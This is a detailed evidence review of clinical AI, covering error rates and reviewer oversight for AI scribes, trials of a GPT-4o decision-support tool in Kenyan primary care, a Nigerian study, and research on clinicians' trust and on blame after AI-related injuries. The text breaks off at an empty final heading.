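Hospitals and family doctors are adopting note-writing tools, known as ambient voice tools or AI scribes. These tools save time, but checking their drafts uses some of it. Suppose a scribe saves a doctor an hour of typing over 30 appointments. Careful checks at two minutes per note would take up the whole hour. If the clinic fills that hour with extra patients, the checks have to become shorter. A study of nine London services found that scribes shortened appointments and let services see more patients, according to Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026).

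Physicians at the University of California, Davis found a draft that wrongly told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain. If nobody corrected such a line, a family doctor who received the letter might add aspirin to the prescription of a patient already taking a blood thinner prescribed elsewhere. The pharmacist would find that the tablets match the prescription, and a nurse would later find that the prescription matches the letter. Each check would work, but all of them would depend on the same false sentence, which makes this a common-cause failure. Another draft at Davis wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes. If that went uncorrected, a risk score that takes diagnoses from the record would count the disease, and the error would have moved back into the data layer.

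Faulty documents harm patients even without AI. Clinical Services Journal's *Investigation finds patients suffer harm as electronic communications fail* describes cases in which hospital discharge summaries were late or incomplete, or staff missed information in them. Patients in England have begun to report similar problems with AI scribes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) recounts that one patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because a scribe had dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination". In another case, the summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

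An AI scribe can also pass on a person's mistake. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. One product carried 11 of the errors into the note and the other carried 12. Of the ten errors that distorted the patient's words, one product carried over eight and the other all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language has little chance of noticing these errors, because the note agrees with what the doctor heard.

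### How often the notes are wrong

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at Davis in 2024, in which physicians rated 356 draft notes from their own clinics. For *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. They then used AI models to search the notes for errors, and told two more AI models to reject every reported error they defensibly could. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the province's tests of 20 products, which had each produced notes from the same two simulated recordings.

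| | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real clinics | 18% had an omission and 11.5% invented content; 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from replayed consultations | 31.3% had at least one verified failure |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Notes by 20 products on two recordings | 12 products recorded the wrong drug; 9 invented content; 17 missed key mental health details at least once |

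If the Davis sample was typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error before review. The sample may not be typical, because the physicians were volunteers and judged their own patients' notes.

These percentages can't be used to rank the products, because each depends heavily on how the researchers counted. Fox and colleagues showed this by rechecking a fifth of their notes under different rules. The AI reviewers upheld 9.3% of the suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes contained a failure. Two clinicians who checked samples agreed with 32 of 33 verified findings, but one of them judged nine rejected findings to be real errors, so the strict count is probably too low. On the other hand, the scribes had no access to patient records, which hospitals often provide.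 Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record would have prevented, lowers the rate to 24.8%.

The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-linked evaluation by another group that found invented content in 1.47% of note sentences. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one such sentence.

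Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Another vendor's comparison, cited by Fox and colleagues, found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In a survey reported by Pharmacy Business, 23% of 1,800 adults in England had noticed errors or gaps in their medical records, whatever the cause. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians. AI drafts did better than clinicians' in a study of discharge summaries at Imperial College London, though the AI wrote them from the hospital record rather than from speech. Twelve doctors who didn't know the source judged 92% of the AI summaries fit to sign with only minor changes, against 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

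### Which errors reviewers catch

A doctor's approval is weak evidence that an AI draft is accurate if doctors overlook some kinds of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial at a children's emergency department in which doctors reviewed 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the record did not support, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. They edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a manager who counted edits would have concluded that review was working. The researchers rated no discrepancy in the final records as seriously consequential, but with so few drafts the trial could easily have missed a rare one.

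Absurd errors are probably the least dangerous, because hardly anyone would act on them. At a Dutch cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch for "plant care". The same tool wrote "continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's advice after a patient had mentioned having cancer, an error that a hurried reader could miss.

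Omissions are harder still, because a reviewer has to remember what is missing. They are the most common error in most of the audits that Fox and colleagues review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox's paper, reports that language models used as checkers do little better than chance at spotting omissions, and suggests this is because an omission leaves no text to examine.

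At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of the 960 drafts with editing data unchanged. Some of these drafts may have been correct. But the average share of words edited ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, so physicians using the same software probably checked its drafts to very different degrees.

### The English investigation

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is investigating the use of AI scribes in hospitals. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reported the launch on 6 August. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives the scope as acute hospital care for adults. Investigators will examine how the tools have contributed or may contribute to harm, what the risks are, and who, locally and nationally, believes they are accountable. They expect to report in summer 2027. There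 are no findings yet, and the investigation itself is not evidence that scribes have injured anyone.

Incident reports can't settle the matter yet, because the regulator received only five about these tools in the year to May 2026 (Patient Safety Learning, 2026). Published research doesn't settle it either. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 52 studies, including four randomised trials. Most of the studies measured whether clinicians liked the tools, and few audited the notes.

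### Buying a tool

Ontario's procurement shows how an organisation can find errors in products and approve them anyway. The evaluators recorded errors in the notes from all 20 approved products, but accuracy of the notes counted for only 4% of the score, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 30%. No criterion had a minimum mark. A bidder needed 371 of 530 points and could have scored 437 even with zero in each of accuracy, system security and bias controls. Suppliers generated their test notes without the evaluators watching, and only attested that they hadn't edited them.

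In defence of the programme, participants in a discussion published by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) noted that the audit's results apply to products in use through summer 2025 and that such tools change quickly. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), also defended it, calling the findings old news and saying that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes.

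The first point is fair, although Fox and colleagues were still finding wrong medication details in August 2026. The second is weaker. Ontario gave doctors guidelines on reviewing notes, but the Auditor General found that the software did not require doctors to confirm they had reviewed them. The Auditor General recommends adding this confirmation, though a tick-box wouldn't give busy doctors more time to read the notes.

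After a hospital buys a scribe, it depends on the supplier for much of what it knows about the tool. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* points out that the models are proprietary, so clinics can judge them only by their output. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they studied. A clinic in the same position couldn't tell whether a new kind of error came from an update or from its own microphones. At Davis, the editing data came from the vendor, and technical problems left the team with note-level figures for only 13% of notes.

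*Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reports that NHS England's Midlands region has chosen Heidi as its sole supplier of AI voice tools. Having a single supplier makes training and support simpler, but a bad update could reach every site at once unless some sites receive updates before others.

### Pressure and workarounds

Healthwatch England reports that NHS organisations have been told to introduce scribes "at pace". The tools' effects on cost and safety are still not well understood, according to *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, the page of a Health Innovation West Midlands programme that helps NHS bodies buy and use them. A manager can easily show the minutes saved, but a harmful omission may surface months later in another organisation. Rasmussen's account of practice migrating towards the safety limit fits this well.

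Some staff start using AI tools without waiting for an official one. Health Tech World's *Patient safety is the missing piece in the AI conversation* (2026) mentions pilots that individuals in the NHS run quietly on their own initiative. In September 2024, a former Ontario hospital employee's unapproved transcription tool recorded patients' details at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The hospital didn't know the tool was there, so it could not have assessed it. If the paperwork that drove staff to such tools remains, banning them may only lead staff to hide them better. A quick route to an approved tool would probably work better than a ban, as long as approval involves a real test.

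### What careful implementation can change

Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses and the revised referral rule in Thailand both improved the handling of a model's output without needing a better model. The wider evidence is consistent with this but is poor. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of AI in real imaging departments. Twenty factors were reported to help implementation in some studies and hinder it in others, which suggests that much depends on how a department introduces the tool. But only one of the 37 non-randomised studies had a low risk of bias, and the single randomised study had a high risk.

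Medical Economics (2026) describes a review which warns that general-purpose notes from AI scribes can disrupt work if a clinic doesn't first validate the tool locally, particularly where the software can't observe a physical examination. A clinic could begin by replaying its own typical consultations through the tool. These could include telephone calls, because two of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations that could not have happened over the phone.

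Davis tried a low-effort way to continue such checks with real patients. Physician volunteers answered a short survey about what a draft had left out, invented or misattributed, and how much harm that could do. The survey took a median of 38 seconds, but most of the volunteers assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested, despite repeated reminders.

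## One AI tool followed from its advice to patient outcomes

Most studies of clinical AI cover one or two steps, such as the model's output or the clinician's response to it. Researchers have followed AI Consult, a language-model adviser used in Kenyan primary care, through nearly every step from its advice to the patient's recovery. Penda Health, a social enterprise, built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o for its 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes clinics that are open day and night and see more than 1,000 patients a day. Clinical officers treat most of these patients. They study for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns, and may then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

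In this arrangement, a clinical officer can reject a wrong suggestion, and the tool can catch an officer's mistake. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought the boy had a cold until an alert pointed out his fast heart rate. Njeri listened to the boy's heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

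### From a button to a background check

In the first version, launched in February 2024, an officer clicked a button and chose one of several kinds of feedback, from a one-paragraph summary to a full review of the case. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Some officers skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. This is a serious gap in a safeguard, because people who are confident but wrong rarely ask for a second opinion. Officers also complained that the tool sometimes recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya and was hard to use when the network failed.

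Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that officers no longer had to ask for advice. Whenever an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to the model without the patient's name. The model returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer can choose to open, and red produces a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the plan or keep it.

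Several of Penda's problems had little to do with the model's medical knowledge. An early design checked the plan only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. In another design, acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of notes the officer was still writing, which set off more red alerts. Once many officers were using the tool at once, its replies slowed down, and engineers had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

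No outside body had to approve any of this as a medical device. Kenya's regulator decided that the product fell outside its remit.

### Harmful and helpful advice in 2024

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had used the button. The panel could compare the officer's notes before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes. The comparison covers the middle of Sebin and Karaman Sebin's pathway from an AI error to patient harm, and also shows how often the tool corrected the officer.

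| | Harmful advice from the tool | Safety concerns in the officer's first notes |
|---|---|---|
| Visits affected | 115 (7.8%) | 547 (37%) |
| Who could intercept the error | The officer | The tool, if the officer acted on its advice |
| Intercepted | 48 (42%) | 67 fully and 51 partly, 118 in all (22%) |
| Not intercepted | 25 adopted fully and 42 partly (58%) | Nearly all the rest: in 420 visits the officer kept to the risky plan |

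According to the paper's results section, the risk was fully mitigated in 67 of the 118 visits and partially mitigated in the other 51. The main table also labels the 118 as full or partial. The abstract mistakenly describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118.

The tool had given helpful guidance in 362 of the 420 visits in which officers kept to a risky plan. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). Experiments on automation bias make it plausible that officers would follow bad advice, but the two percentages aren't a fair comparison. When the researchers later audited the 37 cases rated as major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer could "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing,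 whereas acting on good advice meant changing the plan. If officers tended to leave their plans unchanged, that could explain much of the gap.

Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found that none of the harmful advice had led to an adverse outcome. This is reassuring, but it covers only 67 patients whose final notes reflected the advice. With no injuries among 67 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 67, or about 4.5%, by the statistical rule of three. The records could also have missed patients who went elsewhere for care.

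The 7.8% figure depends on who is judging. Soon after the launch, Penda's own staff rated 99 of the tool's responses and found none unsafe. If 7.8% had been harmful by their standard, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. So the two groups of reviewers almost certainly had different standards or reviewed different kinds of response. The later panel reviewed only the longest kind of feedback, which most officers had abandoned for the short summary by September. One doctor accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns.

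### Fewer errors on paper in 2025

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the background version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over a reported 39,849 visits, but the groups in their table add up to 39,579. The larger total seems to come from two swapped digits, since OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits for the group with the tool, while Korom and colleagues list 20,589.

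The discrepancy hardly matters, because the main results come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes without knowing which officers had the tool. After the first month, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

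Nearly all the authors had an interest in a good result. Ten of the 18 worked for Penda, which built the tool, and seven worked for OpenAI, which supplied the model. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the notes, took part in the analysis and advised on the tool's development. Random allocation and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could have affected the result.

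A harder problem is that the doctors rated the notes rather than the care itself. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. If an officer asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer, a doctor reading the note may count this as an error in taking the history. A tool that prompts the officer to record the answer removes the apparent error without changing what happened to the patient. This explanation fits the 32% fall in history-taking errors better than the fall in wrong prescriptions.

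The tool's effect also depended heavily on the organisation. Penda tracked the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. In the first month this share was similar in both groups, at 35% to 40%, so officers were often not seeing the warnings or not acting on them. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed officers how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest, for whom the software ran silently. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards.

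Coaching probably explains some of the improvement, but Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its instructions during the first month. The measure also has a weakness, because an officer may be able to clear a red alert just by adding words to the notes.

Two patients died even though the software had produced correct warnings about them. One, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, saw an officer who did not have the tool. The software ran silently and produced several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but the officer couldn't see them. The other, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, saw an officer who had the tool. It recommended oxygen in several red alerts, but the visit was early in the first month, when alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. Korom and colleagues judge both deaths potentially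 preventable. In the infant's case, the model seems to have worked, and the weakness may have been in the interface.

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain the difference, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether the background version improves patients' health. From April to July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. PATH, a global health organisation, sponsored the trial, but Penda staff were among the authors.

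The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool, but after adjustment for the clinic and the officer they were 23% lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

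The paper doesn't explain why the two results point in opposite directions, but its figures for each clinic suggest a reason. Because the researchers randomised officers rather than patients, the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients were in the group with the tool and 24 in the other. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients with the tool were more often at clinics where treatment fails more often anyway, the raw comparison would blame the tool for a difference between clinics. An example with invented numbers shows how this works:

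| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic with the higher failure rate. In the trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation. Differences between individual officers could have had a similar effect.

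The adjusted figure is therefore fairer than the raw percentages. But it is based on only 196 failures, and its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The trial doesn't establish that the tool reduces treatment failure, and the raw percentages aren't evidence that it causes more.

### What officers did with red alerts

The trial's doctors also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The doctors considered the officer's response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

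Even if officers had responded wrongly to every neutral or unsafe alert, that would account for only 82 of the 716 unjustified responses. So at least 634 were responses to advice that the reviewers considered sound. For red alerts, more was lost because officers underused good warnings than because they failed to catch dangerous advice. Unsafe alerts are still dangerous, especially if officers learn to clear alerts quickly.

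The reviewers may have been too harsh in some of these cases. An officer may have had a good reason for ignoring an alert, such as a patient refusing a test, but not recorded it in the notes.

### What the trial could have missed

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would have taken about 36,000 patients, by a standard calculation using the trial's assumptions. Even fewer patients died or went into hospital, 14 with the tool and 17 without it, and the confidence interval for that comparison runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. The abstract calls the tool "safe", but the discussion warns against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

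Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. One was a mistake in setting up the records system, which temporarily gave some officers in the control group access to the tool. This led to 45 recorded protocol violations, too few to have changed the result much. In ordinary use, one wrong setting could also switch off this safeguard for officers who had come to rely on it.

Earlier use of the tool may have mattered more. The trial began four days after Penda's rollout ended, in the same network, so some officers in the control group had probably used the tool until shortly before the trial. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes without it. If they kept those habits, the control group would have performed better than officers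 who had never used the tool.

### A second opinion in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied community health workers with a three-year diploma at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. Unlike in the Kenyan studies, a doctor then saw each patient in person. The doctor examined and treated the patient independently, so the health workers' plans did not affect anyone's care, and later compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

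The health workers said the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of cases and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the doctors who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the share with errors was less than one percentage point lower in the revised plans.

Three academic doctors who saw only the written records of 59 selected patients found errors in 63% of the original plans and 16 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. The doctors who had treated those patients saw a fall of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating doctors may have known that the patient had come about something else and wouldn't take the tablets. Either way, a study that relies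 on written records, as the Kenyan one did for its error ratings, may find a benefit that a doctor in the clinic would not.

After the feedback, health workers added 27 laboratory tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, with one positive result in each group. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the model's advice to make sure the malaria test was positive before giving treatment was sound, but the health worker removed the test and left the malaria drug in the plan.

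Abaluck and colleagues also used another language model to sort the recommendations by whether they would move the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's. About 53% would have done so and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they hardly filtered the advice. Unlike the Kenyan percentages, this comparison counts only suggested changes, and it does not show the apparent preference for bad advice seen in those percentages. But the doctors' plans are an imperfect standard, because the doctors also failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia or a urinary infection.

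### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

In the Kenyan trial, reviewers also rated notes higher when officers had the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were about 70% higher with the tool. But the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers were partly grading the model's text. Antibiotic prescribing was no more appropriate with the tool for the conditions the researchers checked. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

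Improvements in care could also have too small an effect on patient outcomes for a trial to detect. Korom and colleagues' results imply that about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it contained a treatment error. Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better, even after an imperfect prescription. If every failure came from a treatment error, only about one error in 28 would lead to a failure. Preventing seven or eight errors in every 100 visits would then prevent about one failure in every 400 visits. A trial would need well over 100,000 patients to detect that difference reliably, but across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the same difference would mean about 1,000 fewer failures.

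This calculation combines two studies with different reviewers and assumes that the tool prevents dangerous errors as often as trivial ones. If it mostly prevents trivial ones, the benefit would be smaller.

Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure, or the harm unnecessary antibiotics do by making bacteria harder to treat. Some outcome measures can also make bad care look better than good care. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect a drug may be more satisfied when they get one. A clinic that judged the tool by how many patients went elsewhere could penalise officers for good prescribing.

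GPT-4o is now an old model. By July 2025, OpenAI had reported that its newer model o3 doubled GPT-4o's score on HealthBench, its test of performance on health questions, and much stronger models have followed. A current model would probably produce fewer than 42 unsafe red alerts in 1,000 cases, so the Kenyan error rates are a poor guide to the errors such a tool would make today. But in at least 634 of the 1,000 Kenyan cases, GPT-4o's advice was sound and the reviewers still faulted the officer's response. A better model would help those patients only if officers made better use of its advice.

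## How failures change trust, and how trust affects safety

Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often failed to act on sound red alerts, but some of the tool's alerts were unsafe. Officers with more trust in the tool would probably have followed both kinds more often.

Trust is an attitude, here the expectation that a tool, a clinician or a hospital will do its job well. Reliance is an action, such as giving antibiotics because of an alert or signing a draft without reading it. A system is trustworthy for a given use if people would be right to rely on it for that use. Trust, reliance and trustworthiness don't always occur together. A nurse who doubts a sepsis score may still act on it because hospital policy requires it, and a patient may trust a chatbot that gives poor advice. Surveys measure trust and override rates measure reliance, but neither can show whether a tool is trustworthy.

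### Can anyone trust software?

Some philosophers think the phrase "trust in AI" is a mistake. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) compares a burglar with a patient. The burglar has seen a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and relies on her to do so again, but it would be odd to say he trusts her. The patient, whose chronic pain is getting worse, goes to the doctor who has treated him for 15 years, whom he trusts.

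Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance in several ways. Annette Baier and Karen Jones hold that we trust people when we count on their goodwill towards us. Russell Hardin holds that to trust people, we must believe they take our interests into account because those interests are ours. Others say that trust includes a view of what someone ought to do, so we can blame them if they let us down. Software has no goodwill or motives, and nobody can sensibly blame it for a death. Hatherley concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. If AI outperforms doctors and they have to defer to it, patients will depend on something that can't care about them.

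Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by listing what trust involves. When we trust someone, we have confidence in them, believe they are competent and make ourselves vulnerable to them. We also expect them to act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation, and we could feel betrayed by them. AI can meet the first three conditions, but Ryan calls that combination reliance rather than trust. Ryan also worries that calling software trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

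*Trustworthy AI* defends the view that AI can be trusted against its critics. It points out that people ordinarily say they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one. Any theory that rules out such trust has to explain why nearly everyone talks this way. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, also objects to Hatherley's argument, partly because some philosophical accounts of trust allow for trust in AI. On one of these accounts, trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring.

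Much of this dispute is about the meaning of the word "trust", and a hospital doesn't need to settle it. Ryan's worry about responsibility matters whichever side is right, because a patient injured by a missed alarm needs someone who can answer for it. Asan and Unver, in *Role of trust in AI-driven healthcare systems*, offer a sensible compromise by treating trust as a matter for the whole health care system, with AI as one component. For the studies that follow, "trust in a tool" can mean expecting it to perform well, which is roughly what surveys measure.

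### Two loops that hide their own evidence

False alarms can lead staff to ignore true ones. In the earlier example of one model on two groups of wards, about 7.5% of alarms on the low-risk wards were true. If alarms are independent, a nurse there has about a one in five chance of answering 20 in a row without finding an ill patient. On the other wards, the chance is below one in 1,000. Many nurses on the low-risk wards would reasonably decide the tool is useless. Once they stop answering alarms, they no longer discover the true ones that might change their minds.

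A long period with few noticeable problems can have the opposite effect. Suppose a note-writing tool makes a serious error in one note in 100, and a doctor signs 400 notes a month. If the doctor checks every note and catches every error, they find four a month on average. After a period with few problems, the doctor starts to check only one note in ten. They now find an error about every two and a half months, and in two months out of three they find none. The tool seems ten times as reliable, which looks like a reason to check even less. Meanwhile, the doctor signs between three and four notes a month that contain serious errors they haven't caught.

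In each loop, staff miss the evidence that would correct their level of trust. A nurse who ignores an alarm may never learn that it was right, and a doctor who skips a check doesn't learn that the draft was wrong. A hospital can supply some of that evidence by telling nurses what happened to patients whose alarms went unanswered, and by having someone check a random sample of signed notes.

Researchers have measured parts of these loops. In their study of reminders, Ancker and colleagues measured a change in reliance, but not whether trust had fallen. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, all the readers saw the ten correct suggestions meant to build trust, so it can't show how much these contributed to the later mistakes. The UK government's 2026 report on the National Commission's research and engagement describes discussions with 117 health professionals and representatives from 31 organisations.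 Participants thought staff were more likely to trust AI too much under time pressure, especially if it seemed authoritative or had official endorsement, and that junior staff might not feel safe challenging it. These views are informed opinion about the second loop rather than measurements of it. None of this work followed the same clinicians from a change in trust to a change in checking, and then to errors that reached patients.

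Patients' trust can affect the data layer. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes an experiment by Reis and colleagues (2026), in which people reported symptoms for a fictional medical case. Those who believed they were talking to an AI tool gave poorer descriptions than those who believed they were talking to a doctor. The effect was moderate for each person, but tests of the model can't detect it because the information is lost before it reaches the model. Poor descriptions could lead to poor advice, which would then seem to justify the distrust. The experiment supports only the link between distrust and poorer descriptions, and the rest is a guess.

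### After a visible error

The best-known experiments on how people react to a machine's mistakes come from outside medicine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them according to how accurate the chosen forecasts were. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

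After a system fails, people can regain trust in it even when that trust is unwarranted. For *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. At first the students expected the aid to be reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation restored trust and increased reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

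Neither experiment involved clinicians making decisions about patients or followed people over months of work. Evidence closer to health care suggests that similar factors matter. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a Romanian study of AI in facial surgery, summarises reviews which found that people's opinion of algorithmic advice depends on the task, the stakes, how visible the errors are and how much control a human keeps.

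A fall in trust after an error may also be justified. If a tool has been right in 95 of 100 cases and then makes another mistake, its record falls from 95% to about 94%, so a nurse who gives up on it has overreacted. But if the mistake shows that the tool has been reading weights in pounds as kilograms, staff should immediately stop using it to calculate doses. To judge whether people overreact, researchers have to specify what the error reveals about future cases as well as how many errors people see.

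### Blame after an AI-related injury

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with written scenarios. In the first, an AI system, a doctor or both caused an injury at a hospital. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when only a doctor was, and said they were more likely to take legal action.

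The second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI worked together:

- **Autonomous:** the AI did the main task and the doctor had only a limited oversight role.
- **Sequential:** the AI produced an output, which the doctor then reviewed or built on.
- **Interactive:** the doctor made an independent assessment and actively combined it with the AI's input.

The business school reports that people blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less inclined to complain, when the collaboration was interactive. It reports no such effect for the sequential arrangement, although that is closest to the review of AI outputs that regulators rely on. The school gives the direction of these results but not their size, so a hospital can't estimate from them how many complaints a different workflow would prevent. Participants were also reacting to a story, and people who have been injured, or their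 relatives, may respond differently.

In a study of mock jurors, 282 adults read about a patient who arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke (AJMC, 2026). An AI system correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding, so a doctor gives a drug that dissolves clots. The drug makes the bleeding worse and causes permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, after the AI has flagged it. In the other, the radiologist reads it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist who read it once, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

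The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the visible effort. A first reading without AI reduced blame and may also improve safety, but the mock trial could not show whether it would catch more bleeds.

Fear of blame can also encourage unsafe reliance on AI. In an earlier juror study, described in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, participants were as likely to side with a radiologist who missed a diagnosis when the AI had also missed it as when there was no AI. They were harsher if the AI had flagged the problem. Radiologists therefore have a legal reason to act on a flag even if they believe it is false, which could mean needless tests for healthy patients. Participants were less likely to side with the patient if they learned how often the AI was wrong, so publishing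 error rates might reduce the pressure to act on such flags.

### What the public requires

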